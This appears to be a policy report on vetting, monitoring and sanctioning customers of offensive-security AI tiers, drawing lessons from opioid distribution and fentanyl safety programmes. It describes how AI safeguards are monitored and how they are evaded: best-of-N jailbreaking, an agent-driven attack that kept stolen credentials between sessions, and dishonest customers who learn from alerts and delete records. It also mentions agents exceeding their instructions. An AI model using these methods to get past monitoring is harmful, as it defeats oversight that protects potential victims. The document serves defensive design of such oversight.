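The invented pool of 10,000 applicants, 50 of them malicious, can show the effects of different spending rules. The original check passes 90% of legitimate applicants and 20% of malicious ones. Suppose that 20% of legitimate applicants and 10% of malicious ones can meet a spend threshold, and that being able to pay doesn't affect an applicant's chance of passing the check.

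The developer could replace the check with the spending threshold, require both, or waive the check only for customers who meet the threshold. As before, B is the average benefit from a legitimate user, and a malicious user does 1,000B of harm.

| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Malicious share | Net benefit | Net benefit if monitoring halves the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
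| Check alone | 8,955 | 10 | 0.11% | −1,045B | +3,955B |
| Spend threshold alone | 1,990 | 5 | 0.25% | −3,010B | −510B |
| Both required | 1,791 | 1 | 0.06% | +791B | +1,291B |
| Big spenders skip the check | 9,154 | 14 | 0.15% | −4,846B | +2,154B |

Using the spending threshold alone is a bad policy here. It admits fewer malicious users than the check does, but it turns away four-fifths of legitimate applicants. A legitimate applicant is only twice as likely as a malicious one to meet the threshold, but 4.5 times as likely to pass the check.

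Requiring both produces the cleanest pool and is the only policy in the table worthwhile without monitoring, but it refuses 8,159 legitimate applicants. The stricter check considered earlier refused 2,985 and brought a net benefit of 1,965B, so a developer that wants a cleaner pool would do better to ask for stronger evidence than for more money.

Without monitoring, letting big spenders skip the check has the worst result. There are 1,990 legitimate big spenders and five malicious ones. The check would have admitted 1,791 legitimate big spenders and one malicious one, so waiving it adds 199 legitimate users and four malicious ones. About 2% of these extra users are malicious, compared with 0.11% of those the check admits, because the waiver adds only people the check would have refused.

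A waiver could still make sense if big spenders were honest enough. Let L be the number of legitimate big spenders, M the number of malicious ones, and H the average harm from a malicious user. The waiver adds the 10% of L and the 80% of M whom the check would have refused, so it is worthwhile when:

0.1 × L × B > 0.8 × M × H

Rearranging gives:

M / L < B / (8H)

If H is 1,000B, there must be fewer than one malicious big spender for every 8,000 legitimate ones. The example has about one for every 400.

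The waiver also saves the cost of 1,995 reviews, but it lowers the net benefit by 3,801B, where B is the benefit of admitting an average legitimate user. Each review would have to cost about 1.9B to make up for that.

These results depend on the invented figures, especially the assumption that 10% of malicious applicants can pay. If 20% could pay, the threshold would not separate malicious applicants from legitimate ones. Publishing the threshold could raise that share, because malicious applicants would know how much money they needed. Big customers might bring larger benefits than the average user, which favours the waiver, but a malicious customer with a large account could run more AI agents and do more harm.

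### Opioid distributors and large orders

American drug distributors face a similar conflict between sales and vetting. The law requires them to monitor pharmacies' orders and report suspicious ones, such as those of unusual size or frequency. A distributor earns more from a pharmacy that orders more, so the customers it most needs to question can also be among its most profitable.

McKesson, one of the largest drug distributors, designed a compliance programme after a 2008 settlement with the government, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) later concluded that the company hadn't fully followed it. According to DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017), McKesson was supposed to set a monthly limit on how much of certain drugs each pharmacy could buy. The government alleged that its distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, got round the company's own system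 to avoid reporting suspicious orders. Between June 2008 and May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious, all related to one customer it had recently dropped.

DEA (2017) describes the same problem at McKesson's centre in Methuen, Massachusetts. Over about five years, the centre processed thousands of orders for the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone that were more than ten times the size of an average pharmacy order, and the company reported none of them.

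The customers in the government's case were independent pharmacies and small chains. The evidence is therefore more about unusually large orders, which small businesses can also place, than about how McKesson treated its largest corporate customers.

In January 2017, McKesson agreed to pay a $150 million civil penalty for alleged violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. The settlement meant the allegations never went to trial. McKesson (2017) said it had made significant changes since 2013. Under the deal, the company had to stop selling controlled substances from centres in four states for several years, improve its compliance staffing, accept periodic audits and keep an independent monitor, according to FDAnews' *McKesson to Pay Record Fine of $150 Million*. The government evidently didn't think a fine and a promise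 to follow the existing programme would be enough.

Congress found failures at several distributors. In one case, McKesson and Cardinal Health shipped 12.3 million doses of opioids over eight years, more than 4,000 a day, to a single pharmacy in the tiny town of Mount Gay-Shamrock, West Virginia, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Issues Second Probe for Nation’s Largest Distributors*.

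*Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff, concluded that distributors hadn't questioned suspicious activity or properly monitored how many painkillers they sent to individual pharmacies, according to Bangor Daily News (2018). The staff also blamed the DEA for failing to stop the flow of pills, so having a regulator did not make up for the sellers' weak checks.

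The distributors argued that they didn't create the demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions written by licensed doctors. The chair of a House subcommittee rejected this defence in a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), citing the distributors' legal duty to "know their customer".

An AI developer could make the same mistake if it relied on a customer's credentials and treated heavy use only as good business. It would do better to estimate, when admitting a customer, how much use the stated work should require. If a two-person testing firm starts running hundreds of agents around the clock, someone outside the sales team should ask why. If the firm has a good reason, such as a new contract to scan a large code library, the reviewer could raise its limit and record the reason.

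Usage limits would work less well for AI than for opioids. A distributor can compare a pharmacy's orders with the size of the town it serves, but a small security firm may have good reasons to scan millions of lines of code. Unusually heavy use is still a reason to look more closely. Diverting opioids on a large scale takes a lot of pills, but one short session with an AI model might produce a damaging exploit, so light use doesn't show that a customer is safe.

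### How Insys got past an independent check

The case of Insys Therapeutics shows how a sales operation can defeat a check run by someone else. Insys made Subsys, a fentanyl spray for cancer pain. Insurers often require prior authorisation for expensive drugs, which means a doctor's office has to explain why a patient needs the drug before the insurer will pay.

Senator Claire McCaskill investigated how Insys obtained these approvals. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *McCaskill Opioid Investigation Releases First Report* describes Insys's great emphasis on getting more approvals, even for patients with conditions outside the drug's approved use. It also describes a recording in which an Insys sales representative misidentified herself on a call about an authorisation.

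The call concerned Sarah Fuller, a patient in New Jersey. According to Business Standard, the Insys employee told the company managing Fuller's drug benefits that she was calling from a doctor's office and that the drug was for cancer pain. Fuller's family said in a lawsuit that she had sought treatment for conditions including back pain. She died in March 2016. Insys disagreed with "certain characterizations" in McCaskill's report, and its chief executive at the time blamed mistakes by former employees.

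A later report from McCaskill's office dealt with the incentives behind such behaviour. It was based on a review of 1.6 million pages of internal documents, according to FDAnews' *McCaskill Slams Insys’ Use of Speakers and Compensation Programs*. Insys paid doctors to talk to their peers about Subsys. It rewarded sales representatives for persuading prescribers to use high doses, and punished those who brought in too little revenue. An outside consultant hired by Insys had warned the company of serious compliance problems.

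John Kapoor, the founder and former chief executive of Insys Therapeutics, was arrested in 2017 (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *McCaskill Issues Statement Following Arrest of Former Insys Therapeutics CEO John Kapoor*), and a federal jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy in 2019. Subsys was also covered by a REMS for fast-acting fentanyl products, so the restrictions on the drug had not removed the pressure to sell it.

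The people who approved payment for Subsys didn't work for Insys and had no reason to increase its sales. Insys still won their approval by controlling what they were told. An AI developer could have the same problem if an account manager coaches a customer on what to write or fills in part of the application. Even a reviewer with no stake in the sale would then be judging the sales team's account of the customer.

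The comparison is imperfect because Insys staff had to deceive another company, while a salesperson at an AI developer can pressure a colleague. Another difference is that the insurer's check existed partly to control costs.

### Separating reviewers from sales

The obvious remedy is to separate vetting from sales. Reviewers should report to an executive who has no sales target, and their pay shouldn't depend on how many customers they approve. The application file should leave out the value of the contract. Reviewers will still recognise a large bank by name, but they won't know how much it is about to spend.

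The Insys case is also a reason to require customers to write their own applications, though sales staff can tell them which documents the programme accepts. For the offensive tiers, the reviewer should call the customer's security lead directly, using contact details from an independent source. An account manager would struggle to stage a short call about how the team gets permission for its tests.

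Salespeople sometimes know useful things, such as that a customer has just changed owners or that an application understates how many people will use the model. The developer can let them add signed comments to the file. It shouldn't pay them a bonus that depends on approval for a more permissive tier, because that would give them a reason to leave out bad news.

McKesson's case shows the weakness of this remedy, which is that a company can design a sensible compliance system and then bypass it. Developers therefore need to control exceptions as well as ordinary decisions. Every exception they approve should have a written reason, an expiry date and the signature of a named executive outside sales. The system that changes an account's safeguards could require this record before making the change, so a verbal promise to a customer would have no effect.

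Even when reviewers are separate from the sales staff, both work for the same company and depend on its revenue. Separation makes it harder for sales staff to influence a decision and easier to discover when they have, but the company still has an interest in the outcome, including an interest in refusing a competitor.

### One standard for large and small customers

A developer can also apply the same standard to every customer in a tier. In April 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to reach legitimate defenders "large and small". A single standard fits that aim if it requires the same level of confidence in each customer, but requiring the same documents from each will favour companies that can afford audits and certificates.

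Large organisations sometimes deserve a faster decision because they can prove more. A bank with an audited security programme, managed devices and a legal duty to protect its systems has already answered many of the reviewer's questions. The reviewer should credit those facts, and do the same for a small firm that can prove them. Once a reviewer knows who owns a company, what it does and how it secures its accounts, its spending probably adds little useful information.

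Customers who spend more could reasonably get higher usage limits on ordinary models, technical support or help with installation, since these have nothing to do with safeguards. Selling faster security reviews is riskier. Even if the written standard stays the same, reviewers are likely to ask fewer questions when they have a deadline and a paying customer waiting, and everyone else has to wait longer. A developer that wants to offer faster reviews could reserve them for urgent needs, such as a hospital responding to a hack.

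### Credits and free places

Credits help people who qualify but can't pay for heavy use. Anthropic gave $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations through Project Glasswing before it set up its $35 million credit fund. Donations can pay for maintainers' time, which credits can't. This matters because a model can produce reports of flaws faster than a volunteer can check and fix them.

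If Anthropic shared the $35 million equally among 1,000 projects, which is not its plan, each would get $35,000, enough to buy 700 million output tokens at Mythos 5's launch price. That would be a lot for one small library but might not be enough for a project that scans its whole code base after every change.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits alongside its first access pilot. It wanted teams with a proven record of finding and repairing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Such a record is much better evidence than spending, because it shows what the team does with its skills. But requiring one excludes people who are new to the field or never had the tools to build a record.

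By April, OpenAI had also provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Scanning avoids the vetting problem, but it doesn't help a maintainer who needs to reproduce an attack.

A free place in a vetted tier would help that maintainer more. The developer could set aside some places for people without a paid plan and check those applicants the same way as everyone else. It would have no payment record as evidence, but it could require a verified identity and a history of public work. It would also have to watch for people who apply only to resell the free computing power. A monthly usage limit on each free account would make this less profitable.

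If a developer does use a spending threshold, it should count free credits towards the threshold. Otherwise a maintainer could receive $35,000 of free use and still not qualify as a serious customer.

### Publishing approval rates by customer size

Outsiders can't tell from published rules whether big customers get easier treatment. A developer could publish the number of applications, approvals and exceptions in each tier, and the typical wait, all broken down by how much customers spend. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such figures in its public instructions to applicants.

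Comparing the approval rates of large and small organisations could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 of each apply, and that 800 of the large ones and 200 of the small ones have an outside accreditation. The developer approves 95% of accredited applicants and 50% of the others, whatever their size. It therefore approves 86% of the large organisations and 59% of the small ones. This 27-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the difference in accreditation.

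The developer should therefore also publish approval rates for applicants with similar evidence. In this example, large and small organisations would have the same approval rate as each other among accredited applicants, and also among unaccredited ones. A gap within these groups would be a reason to investigate, though it could still reflect something the categories missed, such as weaker account security.

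Equal approval rates wouldn't prove that the programme was fair. Small firms may not apply if they expect to fail, and sales staff may help large customers gather better evidence. To test the decisions more directly, a developer could take a random sample of past applications, remove the names and contract values, and ask a second group of reviewers to decide them. If the second group refused many of the large customers that the first had approved, the developer would have good reason to suspect that money had affected the original decisions. The test would work least well for the few giant customers whose contracts matter most to the developer, because reviewers might recognise their applications even without names.

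## Auditing what approved customers do

A developer approves a customer using the evidence available at the time. The customer may later change owners, hire someone with a grudge or have a login stolen, and its AI agents may exceed their instructions. The developer will learn of this only if someone checks how the customer uses the model.

### Why approved work is hard to monitor

A request for a working exploit is a warning sign on a public model, but customers in an offensive tier routinely ask for exploits, so a reviewer learns very little from a single request. Looking at several requests together helps only somewhat. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes a suspicious pattern in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what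 security tools can detect. But an authorised penetration tester asks the same questions in the same order.

Stolen accounts are hard to spot for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the recent misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time. The evidence is a change from the customer's usual behaviour, such as new working hours or a sudden interest in another company's network, which a monitor can't detect without a record of earlier activity.

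Attackers also spread their work across many prompts, agents and sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. An operation against roughly 50 organisations used an AI agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

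### What an audit needs

An auditor needs records of what the customer asked and what the model did. Billing data can show a jump in use, but not whether the customer was testing its own server or someone else's.

The auditor also needs a statement of what the customer is supposed to be doing. "Authorised penetration testing" is too vague, because almost any attack fits it. A useful statement names the systems, the dates and the people, so the auditor can spot sessions that fall outside it.

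No developer can have people read everything, so software has to screen usage first. People then have to check what it flags, because most of the alarms can be false. In the earlier worked example, the original check admitted 8,955 legitimate customers and 10 malicious ones. If automated monitoring flags 1% of the legitimate customers and 80% of the malicious ones each month, it flags about 90 legitimate customers and eight malicious ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. A person who reads the flagged sessions can clear most of the 90.

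The monitoring in this example misses two malicious customers, and reviewing alarms will never find them. A developer should therefore also review some accounts that raised no alarm. Random sampling is a poor way to find so few malicious customers, since a sample of 300 of the 8,867 unflagged accounts has only about a 7% chance of including at least one of the two.

Random sampling is much better at measuring common rule-breaking. If reviewers find no violations among 300 randomly chosen unflagged accounts, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged accounts have violations that a reviewer would recognise. If they find violations in 30, something is wrong with the programme's rules or its alarms. Sampling also means that a customer who has learnt what triggers an alarm can't be sure of avoiding review.

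### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections to it

Many large customers had bought access under zero data retention. Under the older version of this arrangement, safeguards screen each request separately. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results but not the text, so it can count how many alarms an account set off but can't read the text that triggered them.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Mythos-class models, which include Fable. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the records stay with the cloud company.

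Anthropic's staff can't read conversation records by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do so. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

Keeping records for 30 days is long enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts, but a patient attacker can spread an attack over a longer period. If an attack has five steps spaced 12 days apart, the record never contains more than three of them at once. Working this slowly gives defenders 48 days to patch the flaw, so the 30-day limit still makes the attack harder. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but did not explain why the period should be 30 days.

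The rule also makes a quarterly audit impractical, because by the end of the quarter Anthropic has deleted two-thirds of the unflagged sessions. Auditors would have to draw their sample every few weeks or ask the customer to keep its own copy longer.

Anthropic had predicted in its risk report that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider. Many of the companies Anthropic consulted accepted the security argument but found it hard to use the models. When they added a company that stores sensitive data, they had to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Some hold privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and work under rules about who may read them. They objected less to having someone review flagged conversations than to having Anthropic's staff do it.

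### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

At the start of September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a way of monitoring customers across many sessions without keeping their data itself. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses. It divides the work as follows:

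1. The customer stores the records. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems scan the records. They read a rolling window of traffic across sessions and accounts, looking for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs these systems and the data stays in its environment.
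3. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case". This is an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team can send it to the software it uses for other alerts.
4. The customer's own staff look up the conversations and decide what happened. According to Pogorelec, no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills for storage and for reading and moving the data. The customer also has to pay people to deal with the alerts, and a small firm may not have enough staff.

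Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. EFS entered public beta on 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). For almost three months, these customers could use a very capable model while Anthropic had no stored conversations of theirs to search for patterns. Fable's classifiers remained on, which reduced the risk. The lack of stored conversations is more dangerous in a vetted tier, which has fewer safeguards, but Anthropic's retention exemptions already allow it there for internal work.

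### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its alternative first, on 19 August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the customer keeps the records. OpenAI was then testing it with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September.

The main difference from EFS as Anthropic announced it is that OpenAI's staff also see an alert's category and severity, though only the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can share the relevant conversations to support an appeal.

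| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Who scans them | Automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who can read flagged conversations | A few approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
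| What the developer's staff learn | The flagged conversation | No conversation content | The category and severity of the alert |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 9 June | Public beta; Microsoft Foundry not yet supported | Available to approved customers who set up their own storage |

By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the system as an available option with technical requirements, along with two other arrangements. Under one of them, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. It may keep a sample of requests, as well as flagged ones, for automated review. The sample can reveal misuse that did not set off the alarms.

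Safety Retention is more intrusive. It lets OpenAI withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. OpenAI staff may then read the conversations that its classifiers flag, so the company can follow up a serious alert without relying entirely on the customer. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which warns a guilty customer, and it may be unable to read the conversations that raised the suspicion.

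### What is lost when the customer holds the evidence

Customer review works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's key, the bank wants to stop the thief as much as the developer does. Its staff can also check whether a named employee was on duty or a test was scheduled, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to ask.

Sending alerts to the customer fails when the customer is the culprit. If the owner of a sham security consultancy receives an alert, they learn that the monitoring detected their attack and roughly what gave it away. They can then ignore the alert, change their methods or delete the records. The Stack reported that customers store EFS data under their own retention policies, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what would happen if a customer deleted the data early or never answered an alert.

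OpenAI's approach works better against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can act. But it has only a category and a severity score to act on. In the earlier example, more than nine in ten alarms concerned legitimate customers, and OpenAI can't tell which ones without seeing the conversations. It can wait for the customer to share evidence, but an innocent firm may be unable to do so because the conversations contain a client's secrets.

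A developer also learns less from its classifier's mistakes. When its own reviewers find that a flagged conversation is harmless, it can use the error to improve the classifier. Under EFS, the customer's staff find these errors instead, and Pogorelec reports that the providers don't use the data to train models or classifiers. Attacks that run through several customers, such as the one that used keys stolen from software vendors, are another problem, because each company may see only a part that looks minor by itself.

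A developer could fix some of these problems. It could keep a cryptographic hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The developer couldn't read the conversation from the hash, but could later use it to check whether the customer had produced the original record. The contract could set a minimum retention period and a deadline for answering serious alerts, and let an independent auditor inspect some of the records on the customer's systems.

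Technology can also reduce how much each side has to trust the other. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what program is running. A customer could use them to confirm that a scanner does only what the developer promised. Tetali, who works on such systems at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems.

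Customer-only review is too weak for a vetted offensive tier, because the customers of most concern there are the ones that lied in their applications, and they would be reviewing themselves. It is a much better fit for banks that use a public model with its classifiers on. A developer could reasonably require a testing firm that wants fewer safeguards to accept either record-keeping by the developer or an outside auditor.

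### The fentanyl programme

A drug-safety programme for fast-acting fentanyl shows how an assessment can look reassuring while participants break the programme's central rule. The drugs, transmucosal immediate-release fentanyls (TIRFs), are lozenges, tablets and sprays absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden flare-ups of cancer pain in patients who already take opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance to them. A dose can stop the breathing of someone without that tolerance.

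The programme, a REMS, took effect in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies. The manufacturers formed a group to run regular assessments and report to the FDA.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) reports what those assessments found, based on 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Each year the manufacturers surveyed about 300 pharmacists, 300 prescribers and up to 300 patients. The manufacturers and the FDA had agreed that a key message was adequately understood if 65% of answers were correct. After 60 months, 91.8% of prescribers and 88.4% of pharmacists knew that the drugs could fatally slow the breathing of patients without tolerance, and 89.4% of patients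 knew that only tolerant people should take them.

Across the five years, only 5.8% of the prescribers contacted had responded by the time these surveys closed, partly because the manufacturers had limited responses to 300. Nobody checked whether the people who replied were typical. Even a better sample would have shown only whether prescribers knew the rules, not whether they followed them.

There were earlier signs of that. *'Not Good Enough'* (George, 2019) reports that 39.4% of prescribers in the second-year survey said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer. In the fourth year the figure was still 34.2%. The fifth-year survey replaced the question about what doctors did with one about which uses the FDA had approved, so it could no longer detect this problem.

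After the third annual report, the FDA asked for an analysis of health insurance claims. Claims records show which opioids a patient's insurer paid for before the first fentanyl prescription, so an analyst can check whether the patient was opioid-tolerant without asking the doctor. Of 25,322 patients, 12,916 (51%) were not opioid-tolerant. When the manufacturers repeated the analysis for the 60-month report, the share who were not tolerant ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

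Claims data can overstate the problem because they miss opioids that a patient got in hospital or paid for in cash. The FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. But missing records would have to be very common to explain results this high. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* used electronic health records as well as claims. It covered 153,385 episodes of treatment with any opioid that requires tolerance, a wider group of drugs that includes long-acting ones. It found no evidence of tolerance in more than half of the patients.

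The manufacturers' plan for dealing with prescribers who broke the rules relied on sources such as call-centre reports and the programme's database. From the second year onward, the programme's own enforcement system recorded no prescriptions to patients without tolerance. Rollman and colleagues found no report that the programme had removed a prescriber for inappropriate prescribing.

The FDA even weakened one requirement. Prescribers originally signed the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the rules restricted clinical judgement, the FDA replaced it with a statement that the prescriber understood which doses make a patient tolerant, so doctors no longer had to vouch for the particular patient.

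In its evaluation of the fifth year, the FDA concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". G. Caleb Alexander, one of Rollman's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the FDA and the manufacturers had relied too much on surveys and missed chances to revise the programme. He told MedPage Today that nobody had reviewed individual doctors' prescribing records.

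Rollman and colleagues worked from documents that the FDA had partly redacted, and did no new statistical analysis. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, analysed 99,601 TIRF prescriptions that Medicare's drug plans covered from 2010 to 2014, comparing the trend before and after the programme began. Their results are more favourable to the programme.

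Prescribing fell by 26.7% when the programme started, then began to climb about a year later and returned to near its old level, even though fewer doctors were prescribing. The rise coincided with the growth of Subsys, the spray that Insys was promoting aggressively. The initial drop was about the same for patients with and without cancer, so the new paperwork deterred prescribing for the approved condition as much as for other conditions.

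By contrast, the share of first prescriptions that went to patients without known tolerance fell by 22.5%, from about 30% before the programme to roughly 23%, and kept falling by about 2% a month in relative terms. This suggests that the programme somewhat improved compliance with its most important rule, though the fall might have other causes, such as growing concern about opioids, and the study covers only Medicare patients.

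The studies also measured tolerance differently. The manufacturers' analysis required an adequate supply of opioids in the seven days just before the prescription. Fleischman and colleagues looked back over several periods of up to 90 days and counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough in any of them. This more generous test would produce a lower share of non-tolerant patients even for the same group. The share of sessions that an AI developer reports as outside their approved scope would also depend on how it defines them, so the developer should publish its definition and keep it fixed from year to year.

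In March 2019 the FDA changed the rules so that prescribers would have to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies would need that documentation before dispensing (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*). Manufacturers also had to set up a patient registry to track overdoses and other serious harm. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, acknowledged a possible "disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescribing behavior".

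Fleischman thought this was too slow. He told Psychiatric News that such programmes need real-time monitoring, and that the FDA was responding to data that had been available for several years.

### Comparing use with the approved purpose

Much of the evidence that AI developers collect resembles the fentanyl surveys. A tester's certificate shows that they once knew how to work safely, and an organisation's attestation shows that someone signed a form, but neither shows that a team had permission for a particular test it ran.

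A developer that judged its programme by completed forms could report near-perfect compliance while customers attacked systems without authorisation. Records of what customers did with the model are the counterpart of insurance claims. A developer that keeps these records can analyse them the same day instead of waiting four years.

An auditor of insurance claims can find a patient's earlier opioid prescriptions in the claims database. A model's logs, however, show which machine a tester attacked but usually not whether its owner agreed. The auditor has to find evidence of the owner's consent in a document outside the logs, preferably one the owner can confirm.

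The evidence also came from insurers, who collected the claims to pay bills, so the doctors under review couldn't edit it. An AI customer that stores its own logs can alter them through carelessness or dishonesty.

Developers could adapt the FDA's 2019 change by requiring testers to enter an engagement number before using the model with looser safeguards. The number would link to the client's authorisation, the systems it covers and its end date. Software could then compare every session's targets with the authorised systems and pass mismatches to a person. Some targets would be hard to match because different companies use the same private network addresses, such as 10.0.0.5. Emergencies would need an exception, such as letting the team start work and supply the authorisation within a day. A dishonest tester could still invent an engagement, but would have to forge an authorisation naming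 a real client, whom an auditor could phone.

### A specimen audit of a testing firm

In this invented example, a firm with 20 users in an offensive tier ran 1,200 sessions for eight clients over the past four weeks. Its monitoring raised nine alarms.

1. The auditor asks for the authorisation letter for each client. Each letter should identify the systems the firm may test, the dates, any forbidden techniques and the person who signed. The auditor phones two of the clients, using numbers from an independent source.
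2. The developer supplies a list of all 1,200 sessions from its billing records. The auditor picks 60 at random and adds the nine that raised alarms. The firm has no say in the choice.
3. For each session, the auditor compares the user, date, target and technique with the letters.
4. The firm can explain any mismatch, but has to support the explanation with something dated before the session or with the client's own confirmation.

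Suppose all nine alarms turn out to be authorised work. The random sample gives these results:

| Finding | Sessions | Auditor's response |
|---|---|---|
| A letter covers the target, date and technique | 49 | None |
| The tester attacked a machine in the firm's own laboratory | 5 | Confirm that the firm owns the machine |
| The session took place after the letter expired, but the client confirms an extension | 3 | Require written extensions before future work |
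| No letter covers the target | 3 | Investigate |

Three of 60 is 5%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 12 to 170 of the month's sessions. The auditor leaves the nine flagged sessions out of this estimate because they weren't chosen at random.

The next step is to find out what the three sessions have in common. If one tester mistyped an address and closed the session a minute later, the firm needs a better way to enter targets. If the same person ran all three against a company that has never been the firm's client, the auditor should read everything that person did in the past month, and the developer has to decide whether the account stays open during that review.

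At 20 minutes a session, reviewing the 69 sessions takes 23 hours, or about three working days. That is practical for a few hundred firms in an offensive tier but not for thousands of individual defenders, whose audits could use a smaller sample. The method would probably miss a single bad session, since a sample of 60 has a 5% chance of including any particular session among the 1,200.

The auditor doesn't need to read much of what the testers found inside a client's network. The firm can keep the records on its own systems, let the auditor view them there and redact passwords or personal data. It can't leave out a session, because the auditor has the developer's list of sessions. If the firm can't produce the record of a session on that list, the auditor counts the session as unauthorised.

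## Suspending and revoking access

An audit may find a customer who lied, a stolen account, or an honest team that forgot its paperwork. A developer whose only response is to close the account will punish small mistakes too harshly and hesitate to act against large customers. It needs milder and stronger responses, and should decide in advance which problems call for each.

### A scale of responses

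Anthropic and OpenAI use some of the steps below but don't publish a full scale. This is one workable design.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | The tier forbids it, or a classifier flags it | Software | On-screen message with a way to report a mistake | Immediate |
| Suspend a user or key | Signs of theft, or targets outside the authorised list | Software, then a person within the hour | Phone call to the customer's security contact | Minutes |
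| Suspend an organisation | Several users are involved, or nobody there can explain the activity | Senior reviewer on duty | Phone call and written notice | Within hours |
| Lower the tier | Repeated carelessness, weak account security, or no further need | The reviewer who handles the account | Written warning and time to fix the problem | Weeks |
| Remove the customer | Deliberate misuse, a false application or resale | Two reviewers | Written reasons and a right of appeal | Days, with access suspended meanwhile |
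| Report to the authorities | Evidence of a serious crime or of danger to others | A named executive, with legal advice | None if a warning would help the suspect | Same day if victims are still at risk |

Suspending access is a precaution, so a developer can justify it on weaker evidence than removing access permanently. Whether to report misuse is a separate decision. If a thief has used a customer's account, for example, the developer may need to call the police without penalising the customer.

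The developer also has to choose between restoring the standard safeguards and closing the account. Restoring the safeguards lets an honest firm keep working with the public model, although it will get more refusals. If someone has stolen the firm's credentials, the developer should cancel those too, because the thief would otherwise still have a capable model and perhaps the firm's files.

### What the companies' terms allow

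Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. One customer published its approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which limits the approval to the uses described in the application and lets Anthropic revoke or narrow access if the customer uses it for anything else. A firm that applied to test websites could therefore lose access for testing factory equipment, even with the equipment owner's permission.

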